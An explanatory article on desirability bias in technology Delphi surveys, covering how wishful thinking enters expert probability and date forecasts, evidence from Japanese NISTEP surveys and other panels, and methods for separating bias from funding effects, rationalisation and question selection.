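# Desirability Bias in Delphi Forecasts of Technology

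## What a technology Delphi asks and what desirability bias is

Desirability bias, often called wishful thinking, is a change in a forecast caused by how much the forecaster wants the outcome rather than by evidence. It is a particular concern in Delphi studies, which survey experts anonymously. The experts estimate whether or when a development will occur, read a summary of the panel's answers, and may then revise their own. Governments and firms run these surveys on technologies too new to have much of a track record, so expert judgment is a large part of the available evidence.

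In Japan's national programme, the National Institute of Science and Technology Policy (NISTEP), which belongs to the country's science ministry, has surveyed experts since the 1970s. NISTEP's *第12回科学技術予測調査（デルファイ調査・第１回アンケート）へのご協力のお願い* (2024), a call for participants in the twelfth survey, announced about 836 topics reaching to 2055 and said the purpose was to provide evidence for science and innovation policy. An earlier NISTEP report presented the consensus of 2,900 experts as showing what advanced features society would have around 2025. A ministry or a firm will read that consensus as evidence about the future. If the experts answered partly out of hope, it also reflects what they want, and the reader has no way to tell how much.

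Some trust in the method is reasonable. In *The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool*, Rowe and Wright counted twelve studies in which Delphi groups outperformed statistical groups (people whose separate answers a researcher pools), two with the opposite result and two ties. But these studies only compare methods, and a Delphi panel can outperform a statistical group and still lean towards what its members want.

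### One projection through two rounds

Organisers start by writing projections, which are short statements about a future development. One might read, "In 2040, hydrogen-powered aircraft carry paying passengers on scheduled flights within Europe." The word "scheduled" rules out demonstration flights, "paying passengers" rules out freight, and the year makes it possible to check the answer later. With a looser wording, such as "hydrogen transforms aviation", each panelist would in effect answer a different question. A meta-study of 33 Delphi studies with almost 2,000 experts found that the abstractness of a question significantly influenced the answers, according to a summary in Steinbeis-SIBE's *Meta study on the Delphi method published*.

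Drafting the projections for a Delphi study takes a lot of work. *Lessons Learned from a Two-Round Delphi-based Scenario Study* (Schmalz, Spinler and Ringbeck, 2020) describes a survey on door-to-door air travel. The team read the literature, interviewed 18 experts, drafted 51 projections and kept 17. Each of the 17 began with "In 2035" to remind panelists of the year.

In the first round, each panelist privately estimates the probability, usually from 0 to 100%, that the projection will come true by the stated date. Panelists can also write down reasons for and against. *Preparing, conducting, and analyzing Delphi surveys* (Beiderbeck, Frevel and colleagues, 2021) describes a study of how COVID-19 would affect European football. The researchers printed two sample arguments for and two against beside every projection, so that panelists would think about both sides before answering. This was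 meant to guard against several biases, including desirability bias.

Nine invented panelists are enough to show the arithmetic, but real panels are larger. The air-travel study had 43 people in its first round, and the football study had 110.

| Panelist | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | Median | Interquartile range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First round (%) | 20 | 30 | 35 | 45 | 55 | 60 | 70 | 75 | 90 | 55 | 35 |
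| Second round (%) | 25 | 35 | 40 | 45 | 50 | 55 | 60 | 60 | 90 | 50 | 20 |

The median is the middle answer. The interquartile range is the width of the band that holds the middle half of the answers. With nine panelists, that band runs from the third-lowest answer to the third-highest.

Between rounds, the organisers send the panelists feedback. In the air-travel study, every panelist received a histogram of the group's answers that included their own estimate, and a summary of the reasons. The team had collected 504 comments in the first round and sorted them into supporting and opposing arguments. In the invented panel, someone has pointed out that airports would need a supply of liquid hydrogen before any airline ordered the aircraft. Panelists G and H had not thought of this and lower their estimates. Panelist A reads about a manufacturer's test programme and raises their estimate a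 little. Panelist I reads all the feedback and keeps their estimate at 90.

The organisers then report a median of 50% and an interquartile range of 20 points. Beiderbeck and colleagues treat an interquartile range of up to a quarter of the scale as a sign of consensus, so by their rule this panel agrees. Instead of separate rounds, some studies use real-time Delphi, in which software updates the group result as answers come in.

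Panelists may converge because they have learned something or because they don't want to stand apart. Winkler and Moser (2016), in *Biases in future-oriented Delphi studies*, sort errors by the stage at which they enter. They place desirability bias in the first estimates, along with framing (the effect of a question's wording) and anchoring (the pull of any number already in view). They place the bandwagon effect, in which panelists follow the majority, and belief perseverance, in which they cling to their first view, in the revision stage. A wish that most panelists share therefore already influences the answers that the organisers summarise and send back.

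### Dates in place of probabilities

The other common form of forecast is the realisation date, the year or period in which a panelist expects the projection to come true. In its eleventh survey, in 2019, NISTEP asked when each of 702 technologies would become technically feasible somewhere in the world. Respondents could choose "already achieved", "2025 or earlier", one of five five-year periods from 2026 to 2050, or "2051 or later". The first round had 6,697 respondents, and 5,352 responded in the second round, where they saw the first-round results. In *The 10th Science and Technology Foresight*, Yokoo and Koshiba found that when the preceding Japanese survey repeated its questions, the forecast dates moved two or three years later for around 20% of topics, and the spread of dates narrowed for around half.

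Answers to the two forms are points on the same curve. Let *F*(*t*) be a panelist's probability that the projection will have come true by year *t*. A fixed-date question about 2040 elicits *F*(2040). A date question elicits a year, for instance the one in which *F*(*t*) reaches 50%. Under that definition, Panelist E, who gives 50% for 2040, should give 2040 as the realisation date. If hope raises the whole curve, the panelist gives a higher probability in the first format and an earlier date in the second.

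The formats differ for projections that may never come true. A panelist who sees only a 40% chance that hydrogen airliners will ever enter service can give a probability for a fixed date, but cannot name a year by which the chance reaches 50%, so a date question needs the option "never". Date questions are also ambiguous, since one panelist may give the year by which the event is as likely as not to have happened and another the single most likely year.

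Beiderbeck and colleagues used both forms in one questionnaire. They gave some football projections a fixed end date of 2022 and left the date open for others, such as the introduction of a salary cap for players. To compare the two sets, they had to reduce all answers to three classes (never, long term, short term), which lost much of the detail. They advise against mixing formats.

### The ratings beside the forecast

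Besides likelihood, panelists in most studies of this kind rate a development's impact, which is how much it would change things if it came about, and its desirability, which is how welcome it would be. The football study used five-point scales from "very low" to "very high" for both, and a third for the panelist's confidence in judging the topic. Impact and desirability ratings can differ widely. For example, airline managers would presumably rate a ban on short flights high on impact and low on desirability.

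When panelists rate desirability separately, analysts can check whether forecasts and wishes are correlated, but not every programme collects the rating. The 2019 Japanese questionnaire covered importance, international competitiveness, expected date and policy measures, but not desirability. Panelists rated each topic's present importance to Japan in achieving a desirable society thirty years on. That is close to desirability, but a panelist may also call a technology important because its misuse would be so harmful. NISTEP also described the 702 topics with a form of the Japanese word *kitai*, which covers both expecting and hoping for, so the list probably contains few developments that the respondents do not want.

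### The same panelist, without the wish

The cleanest way to define desirability bias is as a comparison with something that did not happen: the same person, with the same evidence, would have given a different number if indifferent to the outcome. In symbols, let *p*(*E*, *d*) be the probability that a panelist states with evidence *E* and desire *d*, where *d* = 0 means indifference. The bias is then

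*p*(*E*, *d*) − *p*(*E*, 0).

If panelist F says 55% but would have said 45% with no feelings about hydrogen aircraft, F's bias is +10 percentage points. For a projection that F dreads, the bias would normally be negative. Nobody ever observes what a panelist who cares about the outcome would have said without those feelings, which is the main reason the bias is hard to study.

The definition is causal and follows the one in Krizan and Windschitl's (2007) review of the psychological experiments, *The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism*. It is narrower than the everyday idea of wishful thinking in two respects. First, a forecast that turns out too optimistic does not establish the bias, because ignorance and faulty reasoning also produce such forecasts. The review gives the example of a roulette player who expects the desired number because it is "due". Second, a tendency to expect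 what one prefers does not establish the bias either. Before the American presidential election of 1932, 93% of Roosevelt's supporters predicted that he would win, and 73% of Hoover's supporters predicted that Hoover would. Both groups could have based their predictions partly on what they knew about the candidates, and that knowledge could also have shaped their preferences.

A biased estimate can be more accurate than an unbiased one. If the evidence supported 55%, F's hope would have corrected an estimate that was too low. The bias is still objectionable because the number no longer depends on evidence alone, so a reader who takes it for evidence is misled about its basis.

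The effect on a panel depends on how widely the wish is shared. Suppose that all nine invented panelists want hydrogen aircraft and that each answers ten points higher than if they were indifferent. Without the wish, the second-round median would be 40% instead of 50%. The interquartile range would still be 20 points, so the panel would pass the same test for consensus with either median. In *Desirability bias in foresight*, Ecken, Gnatzy and von der Gracht (2011) single out this case, shared desirability, as the one in which decisions based on Delphi results may suffer. If some panelists want the development and others dread it, their opposite errors partly cancel in the median, and the organisers may well notice a wider spread.

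### Errors that look similar

Several other faults can also produce a suspiciously high number or early date. They have different causes and would remain even if panelists did not care whether the projection came true.

- A person of optimistic temperament expects things in general to turn out well. Such a panelist may rate hydrogen aircraft as likely because she expects aviation to thrive, while caring nothing about which fuel wins.
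- Overconfidence is too much certainty in one's own judgment, in whichever direction it points. A panelist who puts 2% on the projection when the evidence supports 20% is overconfident, and may have no preference at all.
- The planning fallacy is the habit of underestimating how long one's own task will take. An engineer who dates a new fuel tank from her project plan, and forgets how late her last three projects ran, commits it.
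- Strategic forecasting is stating a forecast that one does not believe because it serves one's interests. A researcher who privately expects 2050 but writes 2035, with the next funding round in mind, does this.

The first of these is the hardest to tell apart from desirability bias, because optimists also give high numbers to good outcomes. Beiderbeck and colleagues measured optimism separately. They asked their panelists two questions about the future of the football industry as a whole, split the panel at the median into more optimistic and more pessimistic halves, and compared the two halves' forecasts. A difference between the halves can reveal a general outlook, but it cannot show whether a panelist gave one projection a higher number because he wanted that particular outcome.

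Strategic forecasters give numbers they don't believe, while panelists with desirability bias believe theirs. Asking panelists to be honest should therefore reduce strategic forecasting but do little about desirability bias, and asking them to consider opposing arguments should do the reverse. Forecasts can also be distorted after the experts have finished. The futurist Andy Hines recalls on his blog, Andy Hinesight, that clients have asked his team many times to remove forecasts the clients considered too negative.

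### Fear can push either way

Fear of a bad outcome can push a probability estimate down or up. Asked about the projection "In 2040, a cyberattack leaves a European capital without electricity for more than a week," a grid engineer may find the idea so unwelcome that she answers 5% where an indifferent colleague with the same knowledge would say 10%. This is the usual form of desirability bias. Another engineer may answer 20% because the consequences would be so terrible. Harris, Corner and Hahn (2009) observed this severity effect in *Estimating the probability of negative events* for a very bad event that people could control. If a panel contains both engineers, the average can look unbiased even though fear has shifted both answers.

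Krizan and Windschitl (2009), in *Wishful Thinking about the Future*, point out that people sometimes lower their expectations of a result they badly want, to soften a possible disappointment. In an earlier review, they had argued that wishes generally influence forecasts less when people know the outcome will soon prove them right or wrong, because they then have a reason not to overstate. An expert who answers anonymously about 2040 has much less reason to fear being proved wrong than a football fan predicting Saturday's match.

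## Desirability and probability ratings inside Delphi panels

The main evidence for desirability bias in Delphi studies comes from Ecken and colleagues' analysis of six panels. Panelists gave higher probabilities to projections they found desirable than to those they felt neutral about, and lower probabilities to those they found undesirable. The differences shrank over the rounds but did not always disappear.

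The neutral projections make the comparison more informative than a contrast between good and bad developments alone. Some people give high probabilities to anything in a questionnaire, and organisers tend to write projections about things already in the news, but either habit would raise the ratings of neutral projections too. Ecken and colleagues found that desirable projections were rated more probable than neutral ones, and undesirable projections less probable. This pattern would be expected if both hope and dread affected the ratings, but also if desirable developments really were more likely, for instance because governments fund them. The six panels therefore establish an association, and other evidence is needed to show causation.

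The result also depends on which projections count as neutral. On a scale from "very low" to "very high", like the one Beiderbeck and colleagues used for football, a panelist who ticks the middle box may be indifferent or may mildly welcome the development. Other studies label the middle of the scale "neutral". If analysts treat mildly welcome projections as neutral, desirability bias has already raised some of the probability ratings in their reference group. This makes the gap between desirable and neutral projections too small, and the gap between neutral and undesirable ones too large.

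Beiderbeck and colleagues ran the same test on their football experts' forecasts. They describe how they did it in their methods paper but don't report the results there. They thought the procedure took too much effort and recommended simpler checks, such as correlating desirability and probability ratings. But such a correlation can be interpreted in several ways, as a study of remote work illustrates.

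### Remote work in 2021 and 2030

Kauffeld, Tartler and colleagues (2022), in *What will mobile and virtual work look like in the future?*, asked 108 people in Germany to rate 35 scenarios. The team had developed these from the literature, open questions to 460 people and six workshops. In one scenario, managers judged results instead of checking every step, and in another, webcams photographed employees every ten minutes. Participants rated each scenario's desirability from −3 to 3, with 0 as neutral. They also estimated, as percentages, how far it already applied in 2021 and how far it would apply in 2030.

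Kauffeld and colleagues report a correlation of 0.33 between desirability and the 2021 percentages, and of 0.43 between desirability and the 2030 percentages. (A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship, and 1 a perfect one.) The scenario averages, which they also publish, show the difference between the two years more clearly. Participants on average wanted 19 of the scenarios and did not want the other 16. The average percentages for the two groups are:

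| Scenarios | Number | 2021 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wanted on average | 19 | 35% | 67% |
| Unwanted on average | 16 | 35% | 47% |

The participants thought that the wanted and unwanted scenarios were equally common in 2021, but expected the wanted ones to be far more common by 2030. Across the 35 scenario averages, the correlation with desirability is about 0.10 for 2021 and 0.79 for 2030. Desirability bias would produce this pattern, because hope can influence participants' answers about 2030 more than their answers about their own working lives.

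Part of this pattern may reflect the timing of the survey rather than bias. The participants answered in March 2021, during a pandemic that had sent many people home with little preparation. Some of the unwanted scenarios described the strains of that year, which participants could reasonably expect to ease or at least not get much worse. The average probability for the scenario in which remote work overloads people and leaves those who live alone lonely fell from 57% for 2021 to 50% for 2030. This was the only scenario whose average fell, and the drop was small enough to be chance. The averages for constant availability and overwork rose by only two or three points.

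Participants also expected technologies they disliked to spread. They expected webcam surveillance to rise from 8% to 27%, and the evaluation of employees by algorithm from 12% to 40%. They expected the largest rise, from 6% to 56%, in meetings supported by artificial intelligence, which they wanted only mildly (0.91 on average), presumably because many of them had noticed where the technology was going.

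The study has some other weaknesses as evidence about experts. The participants had to work at least partly from home, and the team found them by passing the questionnaire from contact to contact, so they knew remote work from experience but were not specialists in forecasting it. The percentages are also ambiguous. The team asked how prevalent a scenario was or would be, but labelled the ends of the scale "not at all likely" and "very likely". An answer of 60% could mean that the scenario will apply to 60% of workplaces, or that it has a 60% chance of becoming normal. Finally, participants rated the scenarios only once, so the study covers their first estimates but not how they would revise them.

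### Three ways to compare the same ratings

Kauffeld and colleagues report a correlation between desirability and probability of 0.43 for 2030 and 0.79 across their scenario averages, both from the same questionnaire. Both are valid, because a table of ratings has a row for every panelist and a column for every projection, and analysts can look for the correlation across panelists or across projections.

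Researchers can average the panel's ratings for each projection and check whether the more desirable projections are also rated more probable. The figure of 0.79 comes from this kind of comparison. Its great advantage is that it captures any wish the whole panel shares. But projections differ in many ways besides desirability, and some are more plausible than others.

A comparison between projections also depends on how the organisers word them. If a panel gives each of four developments a probability of 70% and a desirability of +2, no correlation can be calculated because neither rating varies. If the organisers then reverse two of the projections, for example to "In 2040, no hydrogen-powered aircraft carry paying passengers," consistent panelists will answer 30% and −2 for those two. The correlation is now perfect, even though no panelist has changed their mind. Looking back on their air-travel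 survey, Schmalz and colleagues recommend wording all projections in the same direction or recoding the reversed ones before the analysis.

Analysts can instead take one projection, such as the arrival of hydrogen aircraft, and check whether the panelists who most want it also give it the highest probability. Everyone is judging the same development, so differences in plausibility between developments can't affect the comparison. But panelists can differ in knowledge as well as desire. An engineer who has spent ten years on hydrogen tanks may both want the aircraft more and know more about them than her colleagues do.

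Comparing panelists can reveal desirability bias only if they differ in how desirable they find a scenario. In the remote-work study, webcam surveillance received an average rating of −2.9 on a scale that stops at −3. The standard deviation, a measure of how far answers typically lie from the average, was only 0.42. Dread might have lowered everyone's estimate by ten points, and a comparison between participants would barely have shown it because hardly anyone felt differently. Opinions were much more divided about screens in office kitchens that connect the people there with colleagues at home. That scenario had a standard deviation of 2.07, so it would be better suited to such a comparison.

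The remaining option is to compare one panelist's answers across projections. If panelist F gives higher probabilities to developments F wants than to those F does not want, F's general tendency to give high or low numbers cannot explain the gap, because it affects all of F's answers. But the projections also differ in plausibility, which could explain the gap, as it could when analysts compare panel averages.

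With the full table, analysts can correct for people and projections at the same time. Take two panelists and two projections, hydrogen aircraft and a ban on short flights. F gives the aircraft 65% and the ban 35%, a gap of 30 points. G gives them 50% and 40%, a gap of 10. F rates the aircraft three steps more desirable than the ban, while G rates it only one step more desirable. F's gap is therefore 20 points wider for two extra steps of desirability, which works out at ten points per step. For a whole panel, the same idea becomes a regression:

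*p*ᵢⱼ = *a*ᵢ + *c*ⱼ + *b* · *d*ᵢⱼ + error

Here *p*ᵢⱼ is the probability that panelist *i* gives to projection *j*, and *d*ᵢⱼ is that panelist's desirability rating of it. The term *a*ᵢ represents the panelist's general tendency to give high or low numbers, and *c*ⱼ represents whatever makes the projection look likely or unlikely to everyone. The coefficient *b* is the change in probability, in points, associated with a one-step increase in desirability.

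This is the most careful of the comparisons, but it has a serious gap because it cannot identify desirability bias that all panelists share. If they all want hydrogen aircraft equally, their hope raises every estimate by the same amount. The regression cannot separate that amount from the effect of good evidence that also convinced everyone, so both end up in *c*ⱼ. Correcting for the plausibility of each projection therefore also removes shared desirability, which is the main danger for decisions. Without the correction, shared desirability stays in the data, but so does every other reason why some projections look more likely than others. Isolating shared desirability requires outside information rather than more panelists of the same kind. This could be estimates from people who do not care about the outcome or a record of what eventually happened.

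The test by Ecken and colleagues uses each panelist's own ratings, so Beiderbeck and colleagues had to rearrange their data into one row per panelist per projection to run it. This is better than using panel averages alone. But when the comparison is with neutral projections, the test still compares different developments, so differences in plausibility may account for part of the gap.

### Do panelists expect wanted developments sooner?

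Cuhls, Dragomir and colleagues (2022), in *Probability and desirability of future developments*, found no consistent effect of desirability on realisation dates in a large survey that helped to prepare Horizon Europe, the European Union's research programme.

The survey was an argumentative Delphi. Participants estimated when a statement would come true and backed their estimates with arguments that other participants could see and select. Software continuously ranked the arguments by how many people had chosen them. Cuhls and colleagues compared the votes with the estimated dates. Statements that attracted more votes for arguments about their desirability did not have earlier dates, but votes on feasibility were correlated with the average date. The researchers describe the lack of a link with desirability as surprising but encouraging.

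The result for feasibility makes this null result more convincing because it shows that the votes were informative enough to be related to the dates. Still, a vote for an argument is a rough substitute for a desirability rating. If everyone agrees that a cure for a disease would be welcome, participants may see little point in voting for an argument that says so, and may vote instead on whether the cure is possible. The cure would then look less desirable than it is. Cuhls and colleagues also compared statements with one another, so a participant who badly wanted one development could have given it an earlier date than others did without affecting the comparison.

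The format itself may have helped. Participants who gave a date had arguments about feasibility in front of them, which may have kept them focused on the evidence. To test this, researchers would have to give the same statements to two similar groups, show the arguments to only one, and compare how strongly desirability and dates were related in each.

Delphi questionnaires can also be too coarse to show a modest bias in dates. In *Options for making responsive future strategy to foster sustainability transitions* (Mangelkramer, 2024), experts on German farming and food assessed 15 statements about innovation. They rated desirability on a five-point scale, with 3 as neutral, and chose a realisation date from four periods of eleven years (2022–2032, 2033–2043 and so on) or "never". If hope made experts expect something three years too early, and their dates were spread evenly over a period,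 only about three answers in eleven would move into an earlier one.

Mangelkramer collected the ratings for a different purpose. After two rounds, the study singled out three statements with mismatched ratings, where the experts wanted a change they did not expect or expected one they did not want. In a third round, 21 experts discussed the reasons for the mismatches and what could be done about them. Such statements show that experts can want something and still doubt that it will happen. They are also the most at risk from desirability bias. An expert who wants a change and therefore overrates its chances makes the mismatch look smaller, so a change that needs help from policymakers may not be singled out.

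### What feedback can and cannot remove

Ecken and colleagues found that the differences shrank from round to round. The panelists' judgment may have improved, but the differences can also shrink just because panelists move towards one another, which does not necessarily make the panel's forecast less biased.

Suppose five panelists judge the projection about hydrogen aircraft. If none cared about the outcome, they would answer 30, 35, 40, 45 and 50%. After the first round they see the median, and each moves halfway towards it. Real panelists often move less, but this rule keeps the example simple. The table shows two cases. In the first, only the fifth panelist wants the aircraft and answers 30 points too high. In the second, all five want them and each answers 20 points too high.

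| Case | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Median | Highest minus lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No wishes, first round | 30 | 35 | 40 | 45 | 50 | 40 | 20 |
| One enthusiast, first round | 30 | 35 | 40 | 45 | 80 | 40 | 50 |
| One enthusiast, second round | 35 | 37.5 | 40 | 42.5 | 60 | 40 | 25 |
| All hopeful, first round | 50 | 55 | 60 | 65 | 70 | 60 | 20 |
| All hopeful, second round | 55 | 57.5 | 60 | 62.5 | 65 | 60 | 10 |

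The lone enthusiast lowers their estimate from 80% to 60%. Without the influence of desirability, this panelist would have started at 50% and moved to 45%, so the bias has fallen from 30 points to 15. The median stayed at 40% throughout because it doesn't depend on how far above it the highest estimate lies.

When all five panelists are hopeful, they agree more closely after the second round than the panel with one enthusiast, but the median and every individual answer are still 20 points too high. The first panelist, for example, now answers 55% but would have answered 35% if nobody had wanted the aircraft.

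Feedback can also spread desirability bias to panelists who have no stake in the outcome. Suppose that only the second, third and fourth panelists want hydrogen aircraft, and that each of them answers 20 points too high. The five answers are now 30, 55, 60, 65 and 50%, with a median of 55%. When everyone moves halfway to the median, the two indifferent panelists go to 42.5 and 52.5%. Without the others' bias, the median would have been 40% and they would have gone to 35 and 45%, so both are now 7.5 points too high.

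The statistic that the organisers send back also matters. Beiderbeck and colleagues gave their football experts only the mean, because they thought more statistics could trigger other biases. In the example with one enthusiast, the first-round mean is 46%. If the panelists move halfway towards it, their estimates become 38, 40.5, 43, 45.5 and 63%, and the mean is still 46%. The enthusiast has become more moderate, but the other four estimates are each three points higher than they would have been with the median as feedback. This would hardly matter in their panel of 110, because one person who answers 30 points too high raises the mean by less than a third of a point. It matters more in a panel of fifteen or twenty, or when there are many enthusiasts.

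The measured bias can therefore shrink between rounds while the panel's median forecasts stay just as biased. Suppose that each step of desirability adds ten points to first-round estimates. Suppose also that half of the variation in desirability ratings reflects differences between projections, on which the panel agrees, and half reflects personal differences that balance out around the median. After everyone has moved halfway to the median, a personal difference of one step adds only five points, but a shared difference still adds ten. An analyst who pools all the answers will find an average of 7.5 points per step and report that the bias has fallen by a quarter, even though the median for every projection is unchanged.

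Whether the six panels behaved like this depends on their medians. The panels improved if their medians for desirable projections came down towards a level that the evidence supported. If only the spread narrowed, individual panelists became less extreme but the panel as a whole stayed as hopeful as before. Dropouts between rounds can also change the gap, especially if the most enthusiastic or most pessimistic panelists leave.

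Unlike a median, written reasons can alert panellists to a practical objection they have all overlooked, such as the lack of liquid hydrogen at airports. Reading it may lower every estimate, and therefore the median. But someone on the panel has to raise the objection first, and people who all want the aircraft may be slower to think of it. The football researchers gave their experts separate boxes for comments for and against a statement, which at least prompts everyone to look for an objection. A panel that includes some people who do not want the development probably has a better chance of finding one.

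Agreement among panelists is weak evidence that their forecasts are free of desirability bias, even when they reached it independently. Kauffeld and colleagues counted a scenario as having consensus when the interquartile range was no more than 20 points. For 2030, seven of the 35 scenarios met that standard, with average probabilities between 66 and 81%. The participants gave these estimates without seeing one another's, and they considered all seven scenarios desirable.

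## Other reasons why wanted developments are rated as likely

The participants in the remote-work survey may have been right about those seven scenarios. Things that many people want often happen, and someone who expects them for that reason is judging correctly. The main objection to interpreting a correlation between desirability and probability as bias is that something other than hope can make the same developments both welcome and likely.

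The objection holds even when the correlation is strong. In American presidential races between 1950 and 1982, the correlation between people's voting intentions and their predictions of the winner ranged from 0.42 to 0.68, but Krizan and Windschitl still called for experiments that vary how much people want an outcome. The objection also applies to the six panels analysed by Ecken and colleagues, because the ratings came from ordinary Delphi studies.

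### Wanted technologies attract money and effort

Governments fund research they consider valuable, firms build what customers will pay for, and regulators block some of what people fear. Wanted developments may therefore actually be more likely to happen.

Suppose a panel assesses ten projections. Five are wanted and well funded, and each has a true probability of 60%. The other five are unwanted and unfunded, and each has a true probability of 30%. The panelists know these probabilities and give them as their answers. They are perfectly calibrated, which means that developments they rate at 60% happen 60% of the time, and likewise for 30%. If they rate the desirability of every wanted projection as +2 and of every unwanted one as −2, the correlation between desirability and estimated probability is 1, even though hope influenced none of their answers.

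An analyst who mistakes this correlation for bias might try to correct all ten forecasts by replacing them with their average, 45%. Every forecast would then be 15 points wrong. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecasts and the outcomes (1 if the development happened, 0 if it didn't), so higher scores are worse. Its expected value would rise from 0.225 to 0.2475.

A biased panel could have given the same answers. The table shows four possibilities, assuming that hope raises forecasts as much as dread lowers them.

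| Cause of the 30-point gap | True probability, wanted | True probability, unwanted | Error of the panel's forecasts | Error after moving all to 45% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All funding | 60% | 30% | 0 points | 15 points |
| Two-thirds funding, one-third bias | 55% | 35% | 5 points | 10 points |
| Half funding, half bias | 52.5% | 37.5% | 7.5 points | 7.5 points |
| All bias | 45% | 45% | 15 points | 0 points |

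Moving the forecasts to a common level helps only if bias accounts for more than half of the gap. The analyst can't tell from the ratings whether it does, because they are the same in every row.

Checking which projections came true would help distinguish the effect of funding from bias, given enough projections. With fifty wanted and fifty unwanted projections, about 30 wanted and 15 unwanted ones should come true if funding explains the whole gap in ratings, compared with 22 or 23 of each if bias does. With only five of each, chance could easily hide the difference.

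Yokoo (2011), in *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions*, reports that expert groups judged around 70% of the topics from Japan's first five national surveys to be at least partly realised. Topics that the original panels considered less important generally came true less often, with exceptions in information technology. Technical difficulty was the most common reason for failure, but the experts attributed the failure of an instrument for measuring extremely low concentrations to low need, and the failure of a nuclear waste disposal technology to a social problem.

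The Institute for Future Engineering's *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* (2011) reports that, across the same surveys, the mean importance index was 65.5 for realised topics, 67.2 for partly realised ones and 61.6 for unrealised ones. The unrealised topics had the lowest mean in all five surveys. This fits the idea that demand brings technologies about. The support is fairly weak, though, because the differences are small and importance is not the same as desirability. Experts may also have called a topic important partly because it looked achievable.

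Even a check against outcomes can miss bias if the forecast influences the outcome. In its 2024 overview of the twelfth survey, NISTEP named funding agencies among the intended users and said the results should serve as a reference when they set research goals. If hope raises a panel's estimate for a technology from 45% to 60%, and the higher estimate attracts enough funding to make 60% correct, the forecast will look well calibrated despite the bias.

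Organisers can rule out the effects of funding and effort by asking about an event that neither can change. For example, they could ask airline and railway managers how likely it is that a volcanic eruption will close European airspace for more than a week before 2040, and show both groups the same record of past eruptions. If the airline managers gave consistently lower estimates, funding could not explain the difference.

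### Does it matter that panelists had no control?

Philipp Ecken answered part of the objection in a 2011 comment on the Hinesight blog, which had discussed a draft of the six-panel study. He wrote that the events the panellists rated were "by no means under their personal control", and he thought this highlighted the biasing effect of desirability.

Krizan and Windschitl point out that a runner who badly wants to win will train harder and can reasonably expect to do better. Wishes can therefore reasonably influence expectations when people can act on those wishes. If Ecken's panelists could not influence the developments they rated, they did not have this justification.

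But the reply covers only what the panelists could do. In the ten-projection example, the panelists control nothing, and the correlation is still perfect because governments and customers want the same developments and pay for them. A panelist can correctly expect a popular technology to succeed without contributing to it.

Panelists may also overestimate how popular a technology is. *Candidate preferences and expectations of election outcomes* (2012) found that committed supporters of opposing candidates regularly differed by 20–30% in their assessments of each candidate's chances. The paper connects this with the false consensus effect, the tendency to think that others share one's preferences. Someone who would love to fly on a hydrogen aircraft may assume that most passengers would too, and give the projection too high a probability. Better information about demand could correct this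 mistake. Organisers could check for it by asking panelists how many other people they think want the development, and then comparing panelists who give similar answers.

### People can come to like what they expect

Expectations can also influence wishes. Kay, Jimenez and Jost (2002), in *Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo*, showed this in the week before the American presidential election of 2000. They gave 288 people a survey with one of five supposed expert forecasts, ranging from a 51–43% win for Al Gore to a 51–43% win for George W. Bush. Participants then rated how desirable each man's victory would be. Republicans rated either candidate as more desirable when his victory was presented as more likely. Democrats did the same for Gore, but the trend in their ratings of Bush was weaker and could have been due to chance. People who supported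 neither party showed no such trend.

In a second study, Kay and colleagues told 203 students that a change in tuition fees had a 20, 50 or 80% chance of happening. When the stated chance was higher, students minded a large increase less and liked a large cut more. The stated chance made no clear difference to their ratings of small changes.

These results matter for Delphi studies because experts usually care about their field, as the partisans cared about the election. Delphi feedback also resembles the forecasts in the election survey. If a panelist reads that the median estimate is 70% and then rates desirability, the feedback may influence the rating. Organisers can at least prevent this by collecting desirability ratings before sending any feedback.

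The effect may be weaker for distant developments, because a panelist forecasting for 2040 has little immediate need to accept the outcome. In three field studies, including one on San Francisco's ban on plastic water bottles, Kristin Laurin found that people rationalise a change they expect, but do so more once it takes effect (*Inaugurating Rationalization*, 2018).

Researchers can test whether wishes influence expectations or the reverse by questioning the same people repeatedly. *Wishful Thinking in the 2008 U.S. Presidential Election* surveyed uncommitted young voters four times in the month before the vote. Earlier preferences predicted later expectations, but earlier expectations did not predict later preferences. The result held after controlling for how popular the voters thought the candidates were, so false consensus probably doesn't explain it either. The influence in this study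 ran mainly from wishes to expectations, although Kay and colleagues showed that expert forecasts can change what people want.

Delphi organisers could do something similar by asking panelists to rate desirability a few weeks before the first round and again at the end. If early desirability ratings predicted how panelists later revised their probabilities, and early probabilities did not predict changes in desirability, rationalisation would be an unlikely explanation. Some doubt would remain, because experts form their expectations over many years before the survey, and news could influence their wishes first and their forecasts later. Researchers can avoid both problems by varying desirability at random.

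### Organisers may choose likely good projections and unlikely bad ones

Wanted developments may also be rated as more likely because of how organisers select projections. NISTEP says its guiding aim for Japan's ninth survey was to define "what we should do from now onward". Panels that start from this question will mostly pick developments that they want and consider achievable. Sackman complained in *Delphi Critique* (1975) that Delphi studies rarely chose their questions by sampling the subject systematically. If organisers take wanted projections from existing research programmes and unwanted ones from disaster scenarios, even an unbiased panel will give the wanted ones higher probabilities.

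Extra detail in a statement makes overestimation worse. In slides on how to manipulate a Delphi study, the futurist Karlheinz Steinmüller gives the example of a statement that Germans will be much healthier in 2030 because a basic income allows them to eat well. For this to come true, Germany must introduce a basic income, people must become much healthier, and the first must cause the second. If each condition has a 50% chance once the previous ones are met, the whole statement has only a 12.5% chance. A disaster scenario in which the electricity grid, the backup generators and the emergency services all fail also depends on several conditions, so panelists should give it a low probability however they feel about it.

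Organisers can reduce the problem by building the wanted and unwanted projections from the same quantity. For example, they could take the median of an independent forecast for the price of hydrogen in 2040. They would then ask half the panel how likely the price is to be lower, and the other half how likely it is to be higher. According to the independent forecast, the two statements are equally likely, and neither is more detailed. If the panel answered 65% for the lower price and 35% for the higher one, it might know more than the independent forecasters. If it favoured the wanted outcome for twenty unrelated quantities, better knowledge would be a less convincing explanation.

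### Neighbouring scales can influence each other

Panelists often rate probability and desirability one after the other, and someone who has just given one high rating may give another without much thought. Sackman called this kind of contamination a halo effect. His example was that a highly desired technology may receive more optimistic forecasts than a neutral one, which desirability bias would also produce. But a panelist with desirability bias would give the same high probability even if nobody had asked about desirability.

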